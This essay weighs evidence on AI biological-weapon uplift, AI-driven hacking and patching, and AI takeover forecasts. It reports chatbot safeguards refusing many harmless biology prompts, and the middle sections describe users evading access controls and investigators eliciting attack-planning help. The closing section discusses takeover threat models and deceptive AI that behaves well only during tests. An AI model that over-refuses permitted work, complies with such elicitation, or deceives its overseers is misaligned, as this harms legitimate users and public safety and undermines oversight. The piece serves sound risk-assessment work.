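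People have used chatbots to plan other kinds of violence. Police said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, told a Cambridge researcher that the group was enthusiastic about AI. Some said it had once considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI has stayed conventional, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Since violent people do think of asking AI for help, the lack of biological and chemical attacks needs another explanation.

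### Five explanations

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The models gave too little help | In trials, people do little better with AI than without it, even when its safeguards are off |
| Few people want to do this | Such attacks were rare before chatbots, and violent people who use AI mostly ask about guns and bombs |
| Materials and hands-on skill are the obstacle | People with good instructions still fail in the laboratory |
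| Safeguards blocked those who tried | Companies catch serious attempts, and attackers succeed with models that have no safeguards |
| Too little time has passed | The quiet period is short compared with the usual gap between attacks |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a safeguard's effect depends on the others. It prevents no attacks if nobody tries to make a weapon, or if everyone who tries would fail anyway.

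### How rare these attacks were before chatbots

*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, hoping to make people too ill to vote in a county election. The cult had its own medical laboratory. The attack sickened 751 people and killed nobody.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was far more ambitious. It had trained scientists, its own laboratories and a lot of money. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently made nobody ill. It then released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

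Aum is the best historical evidence that materials and skill are an obstacle, because it had the will and the money but its biological weapons still failed. The case also shows why people worry about AI, since Aum's scientists made mistakes that an experienced specialist might have caught, and a chatbot with a specialist's judgment could catch such mistakes for anyone. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, suggest what such expertise can do. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax for the US Army.

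Leaving out wars and criminal poisonings, a narrow count gives three attacks that injured at least 100 people in the 40 years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022: the salad bars, Matsumoto and Tokyo. That is 0.075 a year, so we would expect 0.3 in the four years since. If attacks strike at random, the chance of four quiet years is:

- 74% if AI left the old rate unchanged
- 55% if AI doubled it
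- 5% if AI multiplied it by ten

The absence of such attacks since 2022 is therefore good evidence against a tenfold increase but almost no evidence about a doubling. Someone who initially considered "no change" and "doubled" equally likely should now give "doubled" a probability of about 43%. A wider definition of an attack would raise the old rate and make the absence more informative, but three cases, two of them by the same sect, are a poor basis for a precise rate. The calculation also measures the combined effect of AI and its safeguards. If AI alone would have doubled the rate and safeguards cancelled the increase, the record would look the same as if AI had made no difference.

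The low rate also suggests that few people want to attack this way. Broekaret and Clarke, who study the Islamic State's use of AI, describe a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin that extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to obtain and easy to hide. Biological weapons are not simple, and someone who wants to kill people can usually find an easier way. But Aum showed that some people are interested in these weapons, and if AI made them easier to produce, some people who now choose guns might switch to them.

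### How much the models help

Researchers measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. Early results were reassuring. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning fictional biological attacks did no better with 2023 chatbots than with the internet alone.

Anthropic ran a similar planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. After this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released Opus 4 under stricter protections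 called AI Safety Level 3, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). In a TIME article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that a user could try to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Making a weapon takes much more than a good written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the work in a real laboratory. Of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene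 therapy.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Earlier forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The last row gives the average forecast of a group of experts and superforecasters, who expected AI to more than double the success rate. This forecast, one of the few warnings about biological misuse to have been tested numerically, was much too high.

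The result for the core tasks is still very uncertain, because so few people in either group finished. AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

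The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, which are small AI systems that screen requests and answers. Those safeguards therefore can't explain the novices' failures. The failures are evidence that the models gave too little help, that hands-on skill was the obstacle, or both. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

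One Boko Haram faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its men could jump over trenches. According to The Decoder, eighteen died in training and eight made the jump.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on hands-on skill as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. But one success doesn't show how many people failed at the same thing, and making explosives differs from working with living organisms. The trial does support them on one point. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

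### Newer models in expert hands

The trial tested novices, using models that are now well over a year old. Anthropic's more recent assessments separate help with making known weapons (CB-1) from help with making new ones (CB-2). The CB-2 threshold concerns well-resourced teams, and according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the very specialised experts they would need.

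| Model (2026) | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2, though "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2 |

Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, a statement it had not made about the models in the laboratory trial. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the company "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which is a decision to take precautions rather than a finding that someone could make a weapon with it.

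*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making errors of judgment, such as overestimating how original an idea was.

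This is strong evidence that current models save experts time, but weaker evidence that they let people do something they otherwise couldn't. The participants' own opinions also deserve some caution. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful as the weeks passed, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises AI companies, agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the CB-2 threshold. But he complains that nobody has explained what result would have counted as crossing it, and he doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden improvement in advance. MCNAIR's review notes how much the decision for Mythos 5.1 depended on tests with human participants. Anthropic also updated its definition of the novel-weapons threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A threshold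 can serve as an intermediate indicator only if people know beforehand what would count as crossing it. The company that sells the model also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### Whom the safeguards have stopped

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with classifiers, ban accounts and sometimes alert the authorities. Anthropic also limits who can use its most capable system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

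These safeguards restrict ordinary users. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly gives models 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026 and 57% in early November. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that in August the company had already made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, while keeping its restrictions on virology and toxicology. Although the safeguards block many harmless questions, they may not be stopping attackers.

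The best evidence about possible attackers comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 separate research efforts that worried it in 30 days of activity. Anthropic described five cases in detail. The users were working scientists who had evaded controls on where people can use Claude, and some had disguised the purpose of their research. In one case, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily.

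Anthropic could not tell whether any of these people meant harm. The same research can lead to vaccines, and people planning a secret attack rarely apply for grants, though a government weapons programme might hide behind ordinary science. How much harm the blocks averted depends almost entirely on what share of these people meant harm. Suppose there are 35 new efforts a month, or 420 a year, and that 1 in 20 of the people who mean harm would succeed without the safeguards and have no other model to use. The blocks would then avert an attack about every five years if 1 in 100 people means harm, but only one in almost 500 years if 1 in 10,000 does.

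AI companies can also stop people by alerting the authorities. In August 2026 police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer after ChatGPT's safety system raised an alarm about his plan to kill his eight-year-old son, according to *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik* (Barić, 2026). *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!* (Uçar, 2026) reports that he had shared his plans with the chatbot for two months and that OpenAI informed the FBI. The case shows that some people describe violent plans to a chatbot at length and that a company can act on what they write, although this was not a mass-casualty plot.

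Other evidence suggests that safeguards let dangerous answers through. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning such attacks from four leading chatbots. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism put simple terrorism-related questions to 27 models and judged about a third of the answers useful to an attacker. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts who tested public chatbots for the New York Times also got very detailed suggestions. If dangerous answers were this easy to get and nobody used them in a biological or chemical attack, safeguards cannot fully explain the absence of such attacks.

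A safeguard that sometimes fails can still be useful, because making a weapon would take many questions over many weeks. If each serious question carried an independent 5% risk of exposing the user, someone who asked 100 of them would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected. Testers who stop after a few answers don't face that cumulative risk. This protection works only if somebody is monitoring the conversations.

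### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can run an open-weight model without being monitored, because the developer has published its parameters. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't ban them. Tech Against Terrorism found that open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. These models are the nearest thing to a comparison group for studying the safeguards on closed models.

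The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models, so the open models of late 2026 are more capable overall than Claude Opus 4 was when Anthropic placed it under stricter protections in May 2025. If those protections alone had been preventing a catastrophe, the danger should have returned once unprotected models caught up. No known attack has followed, which is some evidence for the other four explanations, at least for models of that strength.

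The absence of mass-casualty attacks using open models is only modest evidence about whether safeguards prevent such attacks, because open models caught up recently. Even if they had made attacks ten times as frequent as in the past, the chance of a year without one would be about 47%. Preparing an attack could also take longer than a year.

We also do not know how well open models handle biology. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials for the six other developers it examined, including DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, which make open-weight models. An open model that matches an older closed one at programming may still be worse at advising someone in a laboratory.

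The comparison also depends on attackers readily switching models, which they may not do. The largest open models need expensive hardware or a hosting company, and Boko Haram's members used popular chatbots. If Cronin is right that extremists choose what is easy, many would give up or settle for another weapon when a familiar chatbot refused. Safeguards on popular models could then prevent some attacks even though unprotected models exist.

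We can't yet use open models to judge how well the safeguards of 2026 work, because open models have not caught up with the systems those safeguards cover. When they do, people will be able to get similar help without Anthropic's permission, much as they could download GPT-2 after OpenAI stopped withholding it. If Anthropic is right about what malicious users could do with Mythos 5, its safeguards have allowed some months to prepare other defences, such as better control over dangerous materials.

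### Past models and current ones

Even without safeguards, there would probably have been no mass-casualty attacks using AI up to the end of 2024. The models gave little help, few people wanted to carry out such attacks, and those few faced serious practical obstacles.

In 2025, too, the stricter protections probably averted little harm, and the warning about that year's models overstated the danger. Anthropic was still right to be careful, because when it released Opus 4 it had a worrying planning trial and no large laboratory trial to set against it. Hong and colleagues later tested Opus 4 and other models without classifiers, and the novices who used them did not complete the core tasks more often. Anthropic now says that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked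 misuse of its AI*).

Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance about today's models. A safeguard can go from unnecessary to valuable even if the number of would-be attackers stays the same. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and a safeguard denies AI help to half of them.

| Chance of success with AI | Attacks a year without the safeguard | Attacks a year with it | Time to avert one attack |
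|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 500 years |
| 50 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.255 | About 4 years |

The 1.4 in the first row comes from Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task. The second row is a guess about a much stronger model, and nobody has shown that current models are that dangerous. Anthropic's tests suggest that current models have moved some way from the first row towards the second, at least for people who already have expertise and money.

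Safeguards may be preventing attacks with current models, but the absence of attacks is almost no evidence that they are. Mythos 5 and its successors have been available for at most half a year, which is too short for even a large increase in risk to become apparent. Repeating the laboratory trial with today's models, with their classifiers turned off and enough participants to detect a doubling, would provide much more evidence than another year without attacks.

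## Have warnings about AI hacking prompted enough repair to prevent what they predicted?

Warnings about AI hacking are easier to test than warnings about biological attacks, which are so rare that four years without one prove little. Hacking happens every day, so people can count the flaws that defenders find, the fixes they release and the flaws that attackers use. The main warnings about AI hacking date from 2026 and their deadlines have not passed, so people can decide now what would count for or against them.

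### The April warning and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. This warning has a deadline, the end of 2026, but no probability and no definition of "large-scale".

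Anthropic launched its response, Project Glasswing, on the same day. It gave the model to organisations that run or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

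*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the delayed release in 2026 with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. The publicity was similar, but the 2026 delay had a clearer use because it gave programmers time to fix flaws, and a fix protects every copy of the software that gets the update. People could do little to prepare for fake text.

### Twice as many flaws, and the same share exploited

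By 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded in 2026, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI, Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports. FIRST, an association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for the year. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* says the count passed that total with more than three months to go.

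A high count is not bad news in itself. Many of these flaws had been in the software for years, and someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. The number of flaws that attackers use is a better indicator of harm. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4%, and says it has stayed steady. That sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws:

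- 2025: 0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670
- 2026, up to 13 November: 0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,400

The share would have had to halve, to about 0.7%, for the number to stay the same. A narrower count by Google's researchers is also rising. They found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is about two thirds more per month.

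Neither count measures damage, since attackers might use one flaw against thousands of companies and another only once. Part of the rise may come from closer monitoring. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock reports the recorded and exploited totals separately, not as a ratio, because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the recorded total without making any software less safe. Attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn, so the 1.4% for 2026 may still grow.

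Even with those doubts, the repairs have probably not stopped exploitation from rising. They may have limited the rise, but we can't tell from the counts.

### How much defenders have fixed

Microsoft's updates are the clearest sign of a large response. In October the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), which is more than its previous record of 1,261 for an entire year. In September it had fixed nearly 1,000, about ten times its usual monthly number. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. Attackers were known to be using only one of October's flaws before the fix came out.

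Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, is in a worse position. Anthropic searches it for flaws and publishes a ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's own dashboard, which gives slightly different totals.

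| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 37,966 |
| Those that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Those that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 629 |
| Flaws that the ledger marks as fixed | 217 |

The last two rows differ because Anthropic's 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without answering its report. By that higher count, about one in eight reported flaws has a fix. The gap between findings and fixes is also growing. VulnCheck calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

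Some of the unfixed reports may not need a fix. Maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a huge number of devices, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in making a rival source look bad, but the curl result is a good reason not to treat 37,966 as a count of dangerous vulnerabilities.

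The ledger also omits most of the repairs Glasswing was meant to produce. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without listing the flaws in the ledger, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 serious flaws from the spring still need fixing. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

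The April warning caused only part of this repair. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding only 442 of the year's recorded flaws, about 0.5%. Most of the others came from researchers and companies who had their own AI tools and good reasons to use them even without a warning. One research group's AI agent had found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust by February, two months before the announcement. The warning did lead to Glasswing, and perhaps got some executives to pay for repairs sooner, but better tools explain much of the rest. Those tools also help attackers, so they increase both the repairs and the danger. Because of this confounding, a rise in attacks alongside a rise in repairs doesn't show that the repairs are useless.

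### Why a fix can help attackers

When a company releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Customers who haven't installed the update are then easier to attack than before. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to speed up this comparison, and say the rapid use of known flaws explains the rise in exploitation better than a large number of previously unknown ones. In the BeyondTrust case, one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it by the end of the week.

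Repair therefore works only if customers install the fixes quickly, and many don't. Better bug-hunting doesn't protect organisations that leave those fixes uninstalled. The Zero Day Clock displays data from honeypots, decoy computers that record what attackers try. The seven flaws it named for the first week of September dated from 2017 to 2025.

Finding flaws first also helps only if attackers would have found the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers would find 100 of them, and defenders fix 200 first. If both sides search at random, the defenders fix about 20 of the 100 flaws that attackers would find. If both use similar AI models that notice the same mistakes, the defenders might fix 90 of them.

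The ledger offers a hint about this. Between September and November, the number of findings that it marks as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650. VulnCheck treats this as a failure, because reports sat for so long that other people found and fixed the flaws first. But if most of the duplicates do come from independent searches, they suggest that different searchers often find the same flaws, which is what early repair needs in order to work. (The other searchers were presumably defenders, and attackers may look for different things.)

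The same overlap makes delay more dangerous. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic will give maintainers less time from 2027 because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The company now waits 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, and will cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but it may also leave overworked volunteers with a published flaw and no fix.

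Attackers have so far used only two of the 442 recorded flaws found by Anthropic. At the usual rate of 1.4% they would have used about six, and the chance of two or fewer would be around 5%. VulnCheck concludes that the talk of danger "isn't adding up". The number may be low because the model finds flaws of little use to attackers, because maintainers fixed the flaws before anyone could use them, or because attackers haven't got round to them yet.

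### What attackers can do with AI

The evidence that AI models can hack is now strong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that the newest OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The ability Anthropic warned about is therefore real, but the test doesn't show that the models could do the same to a bank whose staff were watching, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the models' safeguards were off.

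Real attackers are using AI as well. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign against South Korean financial firms in which one hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. Restricting access to Mythos could not have prevented this, because the hacker relied mainly on other companies' models.

Google reported the best candidate for a prevented attack. Its researchers found that criminals had a way to exploit a previously unknown flaw. The researchers believe the criminals developed the method with AI and planned to use it widely. Google writes that discovering it early "may have prevented that from happening". The case is useful intermediate evidence because it involves a real plan and a specific response. But Google had an interest in the outcome, and nobody knows how much damage the attack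 would have done.

### The outages of November 2026

Repair also has drawbacks. Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

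Hurried repair does seem to have caused one of the outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. An update can break a working system, and testing it first takes time that security teams may feel they don't have. The evidence doesn't show that patching caused all the outages, and Microsoft said that its own failure did not stem from AI. Still, any estimate of the harm the repairs prevented should subtract the harm they caused.

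The outages also show how easily someone could score the warnings wrongly. Banking problems and grounded aircraft are much like what people expect from a major cyberattack, so anyone who looked only at the disruption could have concluded that the prediction had come true.

### Thirty years of predicted catastrophe

Lawson thinks the AI companies are repeating an old routine. In 1996 RAND published "The Day After... in Cyberspace II", a study based on a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Government exercises, television specials and security companies' marketing films followed over the next two decades, with names such as Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. Lawson argues that their makers treated disaster as inevitable and assumed that only a disaster, or the fear of one, would make the US government act. Reporters then took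 the scenarios as evidence of the threat.

Iran is a difficult case for those scenarios. The United States was at war with Iran when Lawson published his essay in October 2026, and he judged that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Iran had a strong motive and decades to prepare, but it had not carried out the scenario in the 1996 study.

Defenders of the warnings reply that governments and companies spent heavily on security throughout those thirty years, so preparation may have prevented the catastrophe. The RAND study was meant to help the Pentagon decide where to spend money on security research. But as with the Y2K repairs, the amount people spent is poor evidence of the danger they faced.

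The reply also does not easily explain the attacks that succeeded. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, and the NotPetya malware did billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world in 2017. These attacks were serious, but the power came back within hours and the companies recovered. If security spending alone had prevented a collapse, we would expect at least one of the many successful attacks, somewhere with weak defences, to have caused one. People's ability to repair systems and work around them probably explains a good part of why none did.

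Lawson's history is therefore good evidence that the old scenarios exaggerated how much damage hackers could do. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had been 10% despite all the spending, the chance of going thirty years without one would have been about 4%. At 1% a year it would have been 74%, so the record doesn't rule out a smaller risk.

It is weaker evidence about AI, because for most of those years a difficult attack needed a team of skilled people, who are scarce. A model that can do their work removes that limit for anyone with access to it, but not other limits, such as the difficulty of making damage last. Lawson also points out that the companies want to influence members of Congress with these scenarios, which is a reason to discount the companies' own statements but not the British tests.

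### A forecast that runs until October 2027

On 9 October 2026, Curi reported in Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

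This prediction came from unnamed insiders, though Lawson and others have attributed it to the companies. OpenAI told Axios that it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Nobody gave a probability. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a milder forecast, shared by AI's supporters and critics, that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. That could easily come true without any single catastrophe, so a year of small disruptions should not count as confirming the insiders' prediction.

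The insiders made their forecast six months after Glasswing began, and some of them worked at the companies doing the repairs. They were predicting what would happen with those repairs under way, so if nothing happens by 9 October 2027, they can't use Glasswing to excuse the miss. The only fair excuse would be a response they had no reason to expect, such as an emergency law or a sudden improvement in how quickly people install fixes.

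The April warning is harder to judge because Anthropic issued it and began the response at the same time. For both warnings, the following observations would help distinguish between the explanations.

| What to check by October 2027 | The warning was right, and repair fell short | The threat was exaggerated | Repair prevented a major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that cut off banking, the internet, power or water for a large population for over a day | At least one, with technical evidence that AI did much of the work | None | None |
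| Serious attempts to cause one | Several, including some that succeeded | Few or none | Several, which failed because of recent fixes |
| Organisations that install fixes slowly | They suffer heavily, and so do many of the faster ones | They fare about as well as faster ones | They suffer much more than faster ones of similar size |
| AI models in tests against repaired networks | They still break in | They fail even against unrepaired networks once someone is defending them | They break into the unrepaired version but not the repaired one |

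The last row describes an experiment researchers could run now. Old versions of software still exist, so they could build one network as it stood in April 2026 and another with every later fix installed, then have the same AI model attack both while people defend each. The difference in the model's success rate would show how much the repairs had reduced the chance of a break-in. Like the Y2K clock tests, this would not show how much harm a real break-in would do, or whether anyone would have attempted one.

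The third row needs some care, because organisations that install fixes slowly also tend to be badly run in other ways. It would help to separate the effects of slow repair from those of poor management by comparing attacks through flaws these organisations had left open with attacks through stolen passwords, which the fixes don't affect.

A year without a major attack should still lower people's confidence in the warnings. Suppose an insider gives a major attack that year a 70% chance, a sceptic gives it 5%, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right. If no attack comes, the probability that the insider was right falls from 50% to 24%. If one does come, it rises to 93%. An attack would not prove that the repairs were useless, since there might have been several attacks without them.

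## Would an uneventful transition to advanced AI vindicate sceptics or safety work?

The most serious warning about AI is that it might take control of the world from humans. If AI becomes far more capable than people and never takes control, sceptics will say the danger was imaginary, and people who work on AI safety will say they prevented a takeover. Both groups could be wrong, because the danger may have been real and avoided only by luck.

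A transition to advanced AI is "uneventful" here if AI becomes better than skilled people at nearly all work done on a computer and five years then pass without a takeover. The definition also requires that no AI system acting against its developer's intent has killed more than 1,000 people. The exact numbers are arbitrary. The five years start when AI reaches that level of ability rather than on a fixed date, because a quiet 2029 would prove little if AI were still too weak to take over. The definition covers only loss of control, so an uneventful transition could still include mass unemployment.

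### The case for expecting no takeover

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Both also doubted that AI would cause a wave of election misinformation. In the paper, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades. Of the risks they discuss, they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative. This is when an AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intent of its developer or user.

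Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable at lesser ones. If a robot tried to steal paperclips after being told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models have already shown some deception, but they call this an engineering problem. They think the main defences lie outside the model, in secure infrastructure, financial controls and human oversight. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that controlling AI without aligning it (making it pursue the goals people intend) "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan was still defending the comparison with past technologies in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

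So Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to take precautions. After an uneventful transition, they could say that ordinary precautions had been enough, and that restricting who could build advanced AI would have done more harm than good.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

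*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true risk is lower because governments may slow development. If they do, nobody will be able to score his conditional forecast. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

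As with other warnings of unlikely disasters, one quiet year would barely test the 10% forecast. Three quiet years of AI development at full speed would better test Christiano's 50% forecast. After those three years, someone who had been evenly split between Christiano and a sceptic who sees no risk should give Christiano only a 33% chance of being right.

Christiano doesn't expect today's safety methods to be enough. In Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything). The hope is that AI systems will help find a solution as they improve. If that never happened and the transition was still uneventful, someone with his views would have to consider luck as an explanation, as well as safety work.

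### Two uses of Y2K

Sceptics cite Y2K as a technological doomsday that never came. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* instead treats the repair campaign as a success that people working on AI should try to repeat. But AI lacks most of the features that made Y2K manageable.

| Feature of Y2K | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed date | No. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will necessarily know, even afterwards, whether someone has built AI with general human-level ability. |
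| A known repair | No, for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Programmers can still fix ordinary security flaws. |
| No adversary | No. Thieves and hostile governments can adapt, and a deceptive AI system might behave well only during tests. |
| A test that showed the untreated outcome | Partly. Developers can leave out a safety method and watch what the model does, but only under test conditions. |

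Y2K repairs also lasted. As the post points out, a bank could send its consultants home afterwards because no new variant of the bug would appear. AI developers, however, have to repeat their safety work for each new model, and a method that worked on the last one may fail on the next.

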